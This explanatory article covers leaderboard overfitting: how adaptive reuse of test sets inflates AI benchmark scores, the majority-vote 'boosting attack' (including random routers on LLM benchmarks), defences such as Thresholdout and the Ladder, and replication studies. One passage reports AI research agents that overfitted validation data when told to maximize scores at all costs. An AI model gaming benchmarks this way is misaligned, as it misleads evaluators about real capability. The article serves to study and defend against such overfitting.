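# Leaderboard overfitting: how reusing test sets can overstate AI progress

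## Why repeated scoring makes a test set less reliable

Leaderboard overfitting occurs when machine learning models score higher on a test set because they have been fitted to its particular examples, without a matching gain in ability. It can happen when developers score many models on the same test set and use the earlier scores to guide later models. Researchers and companies measure progress in artificial intelligence largely by such scores, so some of the measured progress may not be real.

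Developers usually score a model with the holdout method, which splits a collection of labelled examples into a training set and a test set. They can do anything with the training set to build the model, but they use the test set, or holdout, only for scoring. According to Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), Woody Bledsoe may have made the first such split when he trained a model on scanned characters from 40 writers and tested it on characters from 10 others.

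A benchmark is a test set that a whole field shares, together with a rule for scoring. A public leaderboard ranks entries by their score on it. On Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, teams repeatedly submit predictions and see after each submission how well they match a hidden set of answers. Benchmarks also stay in use for years. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, appears in more than 15,000 papers. That count excludes the many unpublished evaluations behind each paper.

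### One score on an untouched test set

Take a test set of n examples, drawn at random from some source. A model's true accuracy is the accuracy it would have on unlimited new examples from that source. If the developer finished the model without any information from the test set, every test example is a fresh draw. The model gets each one right with a probability equal to its true accuracy, independently of the others. The test score is then like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and with many tosses that share rarely strays far from the coin's real bias. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts a number on "rarely":

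P(|test score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side is 5% when ε ≈ 0.0136. So a single score lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence, regardless of how the model works.

For several models one more tool is enough. The union bound is the fact that the chance of at least one of k events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two for k models fixed in advance:

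P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

The error therefore grows as the square root of (log k)/n, so it rises very slowly with the number of models, k. For 10,000 examples, it is about 1.4 points with one model and 2.3 points with 1,001. The best of the 1,001 scores tends to overstate its model's performance a little, but still by no more than 2.3 points.

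Hoeffding's inequality is also loose for models that are right much more often than half the time. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) used exact probabilities for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. It found that 50,000 test images are enough to score 257,397 models of 75.6% accuracy, all to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would allow about 550. If developers always fixed their models in advance, test sets would lose little reliability through reuse.

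### The step that fails

Developers revise their models in response to test scores. In an ordinary competition, as Hardt (2015) describes in *The reusable holdout*, a team keeps tweaking its current approach after a better score and tries something else after a worse one. Either way, the next model depends on the test set. This is adaptive reuse, which means scoring a model on a test set when earlier scores on that set influenced how the developer built or chose it. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, lists other everyday cases, including tuning a model's settings against the holdout and using the holdout to decide when to stop training.

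The union bound still holds here, but Hoeffding's inequality cannot be applied in the usual way to a model built from earlier test scores. That use of the inequality requires the test examples to be drawn independently of the model. Here the model depends on them, because a different random test set would have produced different scores, and so a different model.

The argument can be repaired, but the resulting bound is weaker. A score on n examples can take only n + 1 values, so a developer who follows a fixed rule for responding to scores can reach at most about (n + 1)^k different models in k rounds. The list of possible models is enormous, but it doesn't depend on the test set, so the union bound applies to it. Hardt and Recht use this to derive an error of order √(k·log n/n). With 1,001 rounds and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 68 points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.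 Zrnic and Hardt (2019) note in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the rate is essentially the same as cutting the test set into k pieces and using each piece once, which here would mean scoring each model on about ten examples.

Developers can overfit to a test set without seeing its questions, because the scores carry information about the questions. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, stress that the problem persists even when the test set is hidden and there is no contamination (test questions or answers in the training data). It also arises without any intent to cheat, when a careful developer responds sensibly to each score.

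The worry dates back to at least 1973. Hardt and Recht quote a textbook from that year by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, which called the practice "training on the testing data" and warned that it often goes unnoticed until researchers obtain new test samples. A later textbook, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

### A majority vote of random answers

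A bound of 68 points could simply be a weak bound. To show that large errors really can occur, Blum and Hardt constructed what they call the boosting attack, in which a competitor with no knowledge of the task climbs the leaderboard. Here is a version of it for a test set of 10,000 yes/no questions:

1. Write 1,001 lists of random answers and submit each one.
2. Whenever a list scores below 50%, flip all its answers. A list that scored 49.3% becomes one that scores 50.7%, with no further submission.
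3. For each question, take the majority answer among the 1,001 lists, and submit the result.

(Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists where this version flips them. The principle is the same.)

The final submission scores about 60% on the reused test set but 50% on new questions, because it is a vote among coin tosses. This 10-point difference is an adaptivity gap, the amount by which a test score exceeds true accuracy because the model was fitted to that test set through repeated scoring. With 10,001 lists, the vote scores about 79% on the reused test set, but its true accuracy is still 50%.

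Two short calculations give the size of the gap. A random list has an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point for 10,000 questions. After the flips, every list scores at least 50%. A normally distributed quantity is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean, so the lists now average 50.4%. Each list therefore contains a very small amount of information about the hidden answers.

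The vote then adds up these slight advantages. On any one question, 1,001 lists give the right answer about 4 votes more than an even split, on average. The random spread in the number of right votes is √k/2, about 16 votes. An expected lead of a quarter of a standard deviation wins the vote about 60% of the time. With 10,001 lists the lead is 40 votes and the spread only 50, and the right answer wins about 79% of the time. In general the lead grows in proportion to k/√n and the spread in proportion to √k, so their ratio is

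√(2/π) · √(k/n)

When k/n is small, the gain over 50% is close to (1/π)·√(k/n). To keep that gain constant, the test set would therefore have to grow in proportion to the number of submissions. If the models are fixed in advance, it only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

| Random lists submitted (k) | Vote on the reused test set | Vote on new data | Error bound for k models fixed in advance |
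| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | 53% | 50% | 2.0 points |
| 1,001 | 60% | 50% | 2.3 points |
| 10,001 | 79% | 50% | 2.5 points |

The random lists were chosen without using any earlier scores, and with 95% confidence all 1,001 of their scores lie within 2.3 points of 50%. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) makes the same point about its own attack. That one adaptive step causes all the overfitting. If a referee mistook the final list for a fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality would give a chance of less than one in 10^80 that a model with 50% true accuracy scores 60%, yet the attack reaches that score practically every time.

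Voting isn't essential either. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with n samples of d columns of pure noise. An analyst adds the columns whose sample averages are positive and subtracts those whose averages are negative, with the weights scaled to a standard length. The combination has a true average of zero, but its expected average on the sample is √(2/π)·√(d/n). Choosing the signs corresponds to flipping the lists, and the formula is the same.

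Competition hosts have tried rounding the scores. When Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, Kaggle reported scores to five decimals, which hides nothing on a test of 10,000 questions because every score is a multiple of 0.0001. The attacker only needs to know whether a list scored above or below 50%, and a typical list misses 50% by around half a point. Blum and Hardt prove that the √(k/n) growth holds even when reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, and rounding to five decimals stays within that limit for test sets of up to 10 billion examples. Rounding to whole percentage points would not protect the 10,000 questions either. The attacker could keep only the lists shown as 49% or lower, or 51% or higher, which is about a third of them. The vote would then reach about 61%, slightly more than before, because the least informative lists have been dropped. The Ladder and the reusable holdout,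 two algorithms designed for this problem, restrict the feedback in other ways.

Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack under conditions like those of a real Kaggle competition, with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The final vote's score on the leaderboard was strongly biased, while its score on the other 8,000 answers stayed close to 50%.

### Attackers and ordinary developers

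The majority vote is a worst case because the attacker uses every submission to extract information about the answer key and none to work on the task. Ordinary developers tune settings and copy what worked in published models, so most of what they submit was plausible before they saw any score. Zrnic and Hardt attribute the pessimistic bounds to this difference, since the theory allows for an analyst who makes optimal use of every past score to bias the result. They also study milder analysts, such as one who gives old scores less and less weight. If the discount is constant, a suitable scoring procedure can bring the error back to logarithmic growth in the number of queries.

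Copying also makes models more likely to fail on the same examples. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, rather than the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When models fail on the same images, their test scores err in the same direction, so testing a thousand of them causes much less overfitting than testing a thousand unrelated models.

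Yes/no questions are the easiest to attack, because a wrong answer reveals the right one. Feldman and colleagues prove that with m possible answers, the number of submissions needed for a given gap grows at least in proportion to m. Their best attack on ImageNet, which started from the output of a good model, gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions against 50,000 images. The same ratio of submissions to examples yields 10 points in the yes/no example. Feldman and colleagues suspect that a well-meaning practitioner is unlikely to carry out such a sophisticated attack by accident. That seems right for the ImageNet attack, but less clearly so for the simple vote, which Hardt and Recht liken to the common practice of combining several models into an ensemble.

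The attack carries over to current language-model benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi submitted random "routers", each of which sends every prompt to one of two language models, and then combined the routers by majority vote. They used up to 32,768 submissions and let the attacker see a total score only when it set a new record. In 76% of trials on the benchmark LiveBench, the final router ranked first against the original models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. On another benchmark, HELM Lite, this happened in under 1% of trials. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same weakness.

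Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied that question using AI agents that do machine learning research, since an agent can start afresh with no memory. One agent searched for good models on eight datasets, guided by scores on a validation set, which stood in for the reused test set. A new agent then received the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments), and largely matched the first agent's results. A message that short can hold little information about the quirks of particular validation examples. It mostly described familiar choices, such as the type of network and the training method.

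The same agents overfitted readily when the experimenters gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Those advantages disappeared when a new agent tried to rebuild the models from a short prompt.

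## Algorithms that limit what a leaderboard reveals

A benchmark's host can limit overfitting by making the scores it returns to developers less informative. It could instead require developers to choose all their experiments in advance, but Hardt considers this too restrictive for most modern data analysis.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that sits between the developer and the test set. The developer can use the training data freely, but can only consult the test set by sending queries to the algorithm. A query asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of examples that a model gets right. Thresholdout handles each query in these steps:

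1. Compute the average on the training set and on the test set.
2. Compare the difference between them with a threshold T, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, return the training average.
4. If it is above, return the test average plus some noise, and subtract one from a budget B.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Suppose T is 0.04. If a model scores 82% on the training set and 80% on the test set, the developer will probably get back 82% and learn only that the test score is close to that. If another model scores 95% on the training set and 80% on the test set, the training score is misleading, so the developer gets an approximate test score instead, perhaps 80.3%, and the budget drops by one.

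The noise makes the answers differentially private. Computer scientists developed differential privacy to protect the people whose records are in a database. It requires that replacing any single record should barely change the probability of any output. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for all datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and every set of outputs O,

P(M(S) is in O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) is in O)

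(A looser version adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.)

To see why this limits overfitting, take one question in the test set and imagine that the host had happened to draw a different one in its place. The developer would have received nearly the same answers with nearly the same probabilities, and so would have built nearly the same models. But in that imagined case the original question is new to the model, which gets it right with a probability equal to its true accuracy. In the real case, the probability can be higher by a factor of e^ε at most. This applies to every question in the test set, so on average

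test score ≤ e^ε · true accuracy

With ε = 0.01, the expected adaptivity gap is at most about one point. Dwork and colleagues describe the link between privacy and average performance on new data as folklore. Their own theorem also bounds the chance of a large gap. If a model comes out of an ε-differentially private process, then

P(|test score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 6·exp(−ε²n)

which is almost as strong as Hoeffding's inequality for a model fixed in advance.

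Differential privacy also has two properties that suit adaptive reuse. First, anything the developer computes from private answers is itself private, so the host needn't know how the developer chooses models. Second, a series of private analyses is also private, although with a larger ε, even if each analysis depends on earlier results. Earlier notions of stability in machine learning lacked the second property.

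Dwork and colleagues tried Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, if both correlations were at least one standard deviation in size. The analyst then combined up to 500 of the most strongly correlated attributes into a classifier that predicted labels by vote. With an ordinary test set, the 500-attribute classifier scored over 63% on the test examples, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. When the analyst could use the test set only through Thresholdout, with T = 0.04, the overfitting disappeared and the reported accuracy was off by up to about four points.

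In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a real but weak connection to the label. A vote among just those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the algorithm had prevented overfitting without hiding all the useful information.

These experiments used a much smaller threshold and much less noise than the proof requires. To cover 1,000 queries with a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires a test set of about 7 million examples, even with a budget of one overfitting query. The theorem is useful because the required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. Thresholdout can therefore answer exponentially many queries, as long as the number that overfit the training set stays below the order of n², where n is the test-set size.

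### Limits on any algorithm

The simplest way to answer every query accurately, without a budget for the ones that overfit, is to add independent noise to each test average. Dwork and colleagues showed that this gives accurate answers to about n² adaptive queries, whereas exact averages are safe for only about n.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient algorithm can remain accurate for more than about n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to the order of n², so the simple method is close to the best possible. Both results assume, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

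The proofs construct an attacker who knows the source of the data but not which examples are in the test set. The attacker borrows a technique for tracing pirated films, in which a studio puts a different watermark in each customer's copy so that it can identify who supplied a leaked one. The queries serve as the watermarks, and accurate answers gradually reveal the test examples. Encryption stops the algorithm from reading the parts of a query that concern examples outside its test set. After identifying nearly all the test examples, the attacker can easily write a query on which they are unrepresentative. Hardt and Ullman's attacker needs about n² queries to identify each example, while Steinke and Ullman's needs about n² in total.

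Steinke and Ullman prove that the limit holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing power when the data has on the order of n² attributes. These results concern the worst case, since real developers don't send encrypted watermarks.

### The Ladder

The methods that can safely answer many adaptive queries all rely on randomness, and *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) takes up the question of whether they have to. For the narrower job of running a leaderboard, Blum and Hardt found a method that uses none. They avoided the hardness results by promising less. A leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. They therefore define leaderboard error as the largest difference, over all rounds, between the best score on display and the true score of the best model submitted up to then. In terms of error rates, where lower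 is better, and with R_t as the number on display after round t:

leaderboard error = max over t of | R_t − (lowest true error among models 1 to t) |

Their algorithm, the Ladder, has one setting, the step η. If a submission's error on the test set is lower than the displayed best by more than η, the Ladder displays the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the display stays as it was. With a step of 0.01, four submissions might go like this:

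| Submission | Error on the test set | Must be below | Display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.304 | – | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.281 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The second and fourth developers see no change. They cannot tell whether their models were slightly better than the best or much worse.

The Ladder's displayed score can change only about 1/η times, because each change lowers it by at least η and it can't go below zero. A list of the rounds when the score changed, with the new values, records everything the Ladder revealed during a competition. For 1,001 submissions and η = 0.01, that list takes at most about 1,900 bits. A leaderboard that shows every exact score on 10,000 questions can reveal up to about 13,300 bits over the same number of submissions. With fewer possible histories, there are fewer models a developer could have reached, so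 the union bound over those models gives a smaller error.

A smaller step makes the display more precise but lets it change more often, which allows more overfitting. Blum and Hardt balance the two and obtain a leaderboard error of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

for k submissions. They also prove that no method can do better than the order of √((log k)/n), even if developers fix all their models in advance.

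With n = 10,000 and constants ignored, increasing the number of submissions from 1,001 to 10,001 raises the upper bound only from 0.117 to 0.123 and the lower bound from 0.026 to 0.030. An ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error, by contrast, grows with the square root of the number of submissions. But the guarantee is loose: with the proof's constants included, it is about 16 points for 1,001 submissions. That is better than the 68 points for an ordinary leaderboard, but it requires a step of about 0.05, and a competition that ignored improvements smaller than five points would be of little use to most entrants.

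A competition can run a separate Ladder for each team, but this fails if teams open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test-set size sufficient to keep the error at a given level grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt instead run one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, which works however many accounts a team has.

### A version without a fixed step

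A host can't easily choose a good step before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a parameter-free Ladder, which sets the step from the data. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each question and computes the standard deviation s of the differences. The new submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error, s/√n, where n is the number of questions.

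This makes the step smaller for similar models. On a test of 10,000 questions, the step is about 0.2 points if two models differ in correctness on 4% of the questions and about 0.6 points if they differ on 40%. The rule amounts to a paired t-test at a significance level of about 0.15. Blum and Hardt call it mainly heuristic, because adaptive reuse breaks the test's assumptions and the rule doesn't correct for repeated testing.

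They tested the Ladder in their simulation of the majority-vote attack. Because the Ladder reveals nothing about lists that don't set a new record, they adapted the attack so that the attacker voted only with the lists that did. The error stayed within the range that chance alone would produce among the random lists. Records soon become rare, and 1,001 random lists set only about seven on average, so the attacker has very few useful votes.

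Blum and Hardt then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a 200-team Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. On the final, private leaderboard, the only change in the top ten was a swap between sixth and eighth place. Such swaps are well within the noise, since only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the leader on the private data.

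The replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a good ranking. It can't show much about whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, because there was little overfitting to Kaggle's own leaderboard in that competition. The teams were also responding to Kaggle's scores, and might have behaved differently if they had seen the Ladder's.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found a weakness in the original algorithm. An attacker who already knows the answers to some easy questions can get many of them wrong at first and correct a few more with each random list. The lists then keep setting records, so the Ladder keeps giving feedback. Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to both the comparison and the displayed score. In a simulation where the attacker received feedback on every list, noise three times as large as the natural spread of a random list's score mostly neutralized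 the attack. For 10,000 yes/no questions, that noise would be about 1.5 points.

The noise also improves the error bound from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples and 1,001 submissions, the bound falls from 0.117 to about 0.095, again ignoring constants. Hardt proved that no algorithm whose displayed records stay close to the actual test scores can improve on n^(−1/3). Improving on n^(−0.4) would also be hard, because it would give a better method for general adaptive queries than any known at the time.

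### Developers who imitate the Ladder

Few developers have used a Ladder, but Blum and Hardt suggest that some may in effect run the algorithm themselves by checking only whether a new model scores well above the previous best. That could explain why reusing a test set sometimes does little damage, even when the leaderboard shows exact scores.

The explanation assumes that developers show a good deal of restraint. A developer who keeps a change because the error rate fell from 30.4% to 29.7% has used information that a Ladder with a step of 0.01 would have withheld.

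It also assumes that there is a single score to improve. Language-model benchmarks often report results on many tasks, and users care about different ones. Allouah and Duchi studied what happens when a leaderboard has to track the best model under any weighting of several criteria. Take three models and two tasks:

| Model | Error on task 1 | Error on task 2 | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
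| A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If the developers submit them in this order, B sets a record for users who weight the tasks equally. C then sets one for users who care only about task 2, although its average is no better than A's. When models are ranked on a single score, only a limited number can beat the record by a clear margin, and the Ladder's guarantee depends on that limit. With more criteria, the possible number of records grows exponentially, and each one gives developers more information about the test set.

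Allouah and Duchi calculate how large the test set must be to maintain a fixed accuracy as the number of submissions, k, grows. For any fixed number of criteria, the size grows as log k, as it does for the Ladder. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the size grows as √k. If submissions increase from 10,000 to a million, log k rises by half and √k rises tenfold. Arbitrary adaptive queries also require √k growth, so tracking only the best models no longer improves the rate. Publishing only the name of a near-best model doesn't improve it either.

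Restricting the comparisons helps. If users can rank models only on individual tasks, not on combinations of them, the required test-set size reaches √k only when the number of criteria is of order k, rather than log k. Allouah and Duchi also give a Frontier Ladder, which records a new model only if it improves on the earlier ones by a margin under some permitted weighting. When there are few criteria, the test set it needs is close to the smallest possible.

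The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it leaves open whether five or ten tasks are already too many. To test this, Allouah and Duchi ran two versions of their random-router attack. In one, the attacker saw only record-setting total scores. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on one. They ran 250 trials on each of four benchmarks with five to ten criteria. For each trial, they recorded the largest gap between the best displayed score and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives the 90th percentile of that gap, in percentage points, and the share of trials in which the final router came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

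| Benchmark | Gap, task scores | Gap, single score | False winners, task scores | False winners, single score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

Task scores made the attack more effective on every benchmark, especially HELM Lite. The single-score results are also worse than an implicit Ladder might suggest, but in those tests the attacker learned of every record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% with a single score, but only to 66.8% with task scores. Larger margins reduced the rate further but hid some real improvements.

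Allouah and Duchi don't claim that ordinary development leads to gaps of this size. They argue that the mostly reassuring results from single-score benchmarks, in image recognition and on Kaggle, may not hold for benchmarks with many scores. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and then check whether the gains persisted on fresh data.

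## What new test sets showed about old scores

One way to find out how much reuse has inflated old scores is to collect new examples and score the old models on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), after almost ten years of intensive reuse. For each benchmark, they followed the original procedure to make a fresh test set, one that no earlier developer could have tuned a model to.

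### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The creators of both benchmarks had started with a large pool of images from the internet and paid people to pick out the ones that matched a label. Recht and colleagues repeated these steps as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they used the same source, a larger collection called Tiny Images, and copied the mix of keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, the team searched Flickr for photos from a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, selected the correct ones under instructions close to the originals.

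The new test sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues kept them small in case the original creators had used up the easier images in the pool. For the old ImageNet scores, they used the 50,000-image validation set, because most researchers had developed and tested their models on it.

They then scored about a decade's worth of models, using published code and, where possible, the original trained networks. The models ranged from methods that predate modern deep learning, through the 2012 network AlexNet, to the best systems of 2018. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

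| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop | Rank, old → new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 30 → 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
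| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

ImageNet researchers also report top-5 accuracy, which counts a model as right if the correct class is among its five best guesses. By that measure, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The best entry in the 2013 ImageNet competition had reached 89%, so the drop equaled about five years of progress.

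### Splitting the drop into parts

Write S for a model's score on a test set and A for its true accuracy on the source of that test set. The drop then splits into three parts:

S_old − S_new = (S_old − A_old) + (A_old − A_new) + (A_new − S_new)

- S_old − A_old is the adaptivity gap. Strictly, it also contains the chance error of the old test set, which is small for 50,000 images.
- A_old − A_new is the distribution gap, the difference in the model's true accuracy between the two sources. It is positive if the new images are harder.
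- A_new − S_new is the sampling error of the new test set.

Sampling error can't explain the drops, since with 10,000 images it is very unlikely to exceed two points.

The other two parts are harder to separate, because nobody can observe A_old or A_new directly. Recht and colleagues therefore compared the drop for older and newer models. Newer models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so they should have larger adaptivity gaps. If overfitting were the main cause of the drop, improvements on the old test set would shrink on the new one or, in the extreme case, disappear.

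The improvements grew instead. Straight lines fitted the results well, with accuracies in percent:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

When models' accuracy on the new test sets was plotted against their accuracy on the old ones, the 95% confidence interval for the slope was 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and by 28.2 points on the new ones. The models' rankings hardly changed.

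A slope above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that newer models cope better with new data. Harder images cost a model at 98% fewer points than a model at 88%, simply because the better model makes fewer mistakes to begin with. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this, in which each network has a skill s and the images have difficulties that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

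accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every model. The four CIFAR-10 models in the table fit this closely, with falls of 0.44 to 0.48. So a uniformly harder test set is enough to produce the steep slope of 1.69, and there is no sign that the newer models lost more. On ImageNet, the fall is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet. PNASNet's slightly larger fall could come from mild overfitting or from more varied images.

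Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot show whether reuse raised every model's score by about the same amount, because that would not change the slope or the rankings. To detect such an increase, researchers would need new examples from exactly the same source, such as a random half of the original test set that its creators had kept hidden for years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such data for either benchmark.

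### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how people had selected the images caused most of the drop. They measured each image's selection frequency, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who said it showed a given class. They then assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr pool and removed incorrect images from each by hand.

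| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the frequencies of the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule moved the average score by about 14 points, roughly the range of scores among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The main results come from the matched set. The old images had an average frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements, so the matched set should have been about as easy as the old one.

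Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that matching Flickr images to ImageNet images by the share of workers who selected them left the two sets different in quality. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured shares were noisy. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images for quality, while the Flickr pool still contained many poor ones. A Flickr image that seven out of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have scored that high by luck than an ImageNet image with the same result.

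Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. After ten flips of each, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time and look like perfect matches, but more flips would show that they are fair. In a simple model of the selection process, the new test set is a blend of the intended images and the unfiltered pool. With ten workers per image and the settings they use as an illustration, the pool makes up 29% of the blend.

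Engstrom and colleagues then collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures were higher than before, probably because they screened their workers. Next they estimated how the models would have scored if the new images had truly matched the old ones. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. Two simpler corrections left drops of 5.7 and 4.6 points, so the exact figure depends on the method, but each correction removed at least half of the drop. The remainder could be overfitting, a real difference between the sources or a bias that they didn't model, such as some workers being stricter than others.

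The correction also lowered the ImageNet slope to 1.01, give or take 0.09. A 10-point improvement on the old images therefore corresponded to about 10 points on the new ones, no longer clearly more. At the low end of that range, it would correspond to 9.2 points, so a small amount of overfitting is still possible.

### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle competitions come close to the experiment that was impossible for ImageNet. Kaggle splits each test set, usually at random, into a public part used for the running leaderboard and a private part used to pick the winner. The private scores stay hidden until the competition ends. When the split is random, there is no distribution gap between the two parts, so any difference between a model's two scores beyond sampling error is an adaptivity gap, even if every model shares it.

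*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, submissions' private scores were generally close to their public scores.

The largest competition received 35,247 submissions and had 249,344 public test examples. One attacker using that many submissions for the majority-vote attack on as many yes/no questions as there were test examples would have inflated the final score by about 12 points. Roelofs and colleagues found no large effect in any of the most popular competitions.

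Overfitting should be worst among the top submissions, so they also examined the top 10% in the four largest competitions scored on accuracy. In two of them, the public and private scores still agreed closely. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the public scores were about a point higher than the private ones. In a speech-recognition contest, the private scores were about a point higher, which overfitting can't explain.

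A more sensitive test did find irregularities. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of its mistakes would produce a difference as large as the real one. In most of the four competitions, large differences were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. Teams' first submissions, which had the least opportunity to adapt, came closest to chance. Some overfitting therefore probably took place. But the test treats each submission as if it had its own random split, when a split that happens to favor one model also favors similar ones. And with hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

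Five of the 34 competitions had unusually high public scores on average. The organizers of one confirmed that the split didn't produce two comparable halves. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had very small test sets. One had 90 public examples, and the others had 209 and 100 private examples. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers and suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. Treating the competition with 90 public examples as an outlier is debatable, since overfitting is easiest on a small test set.

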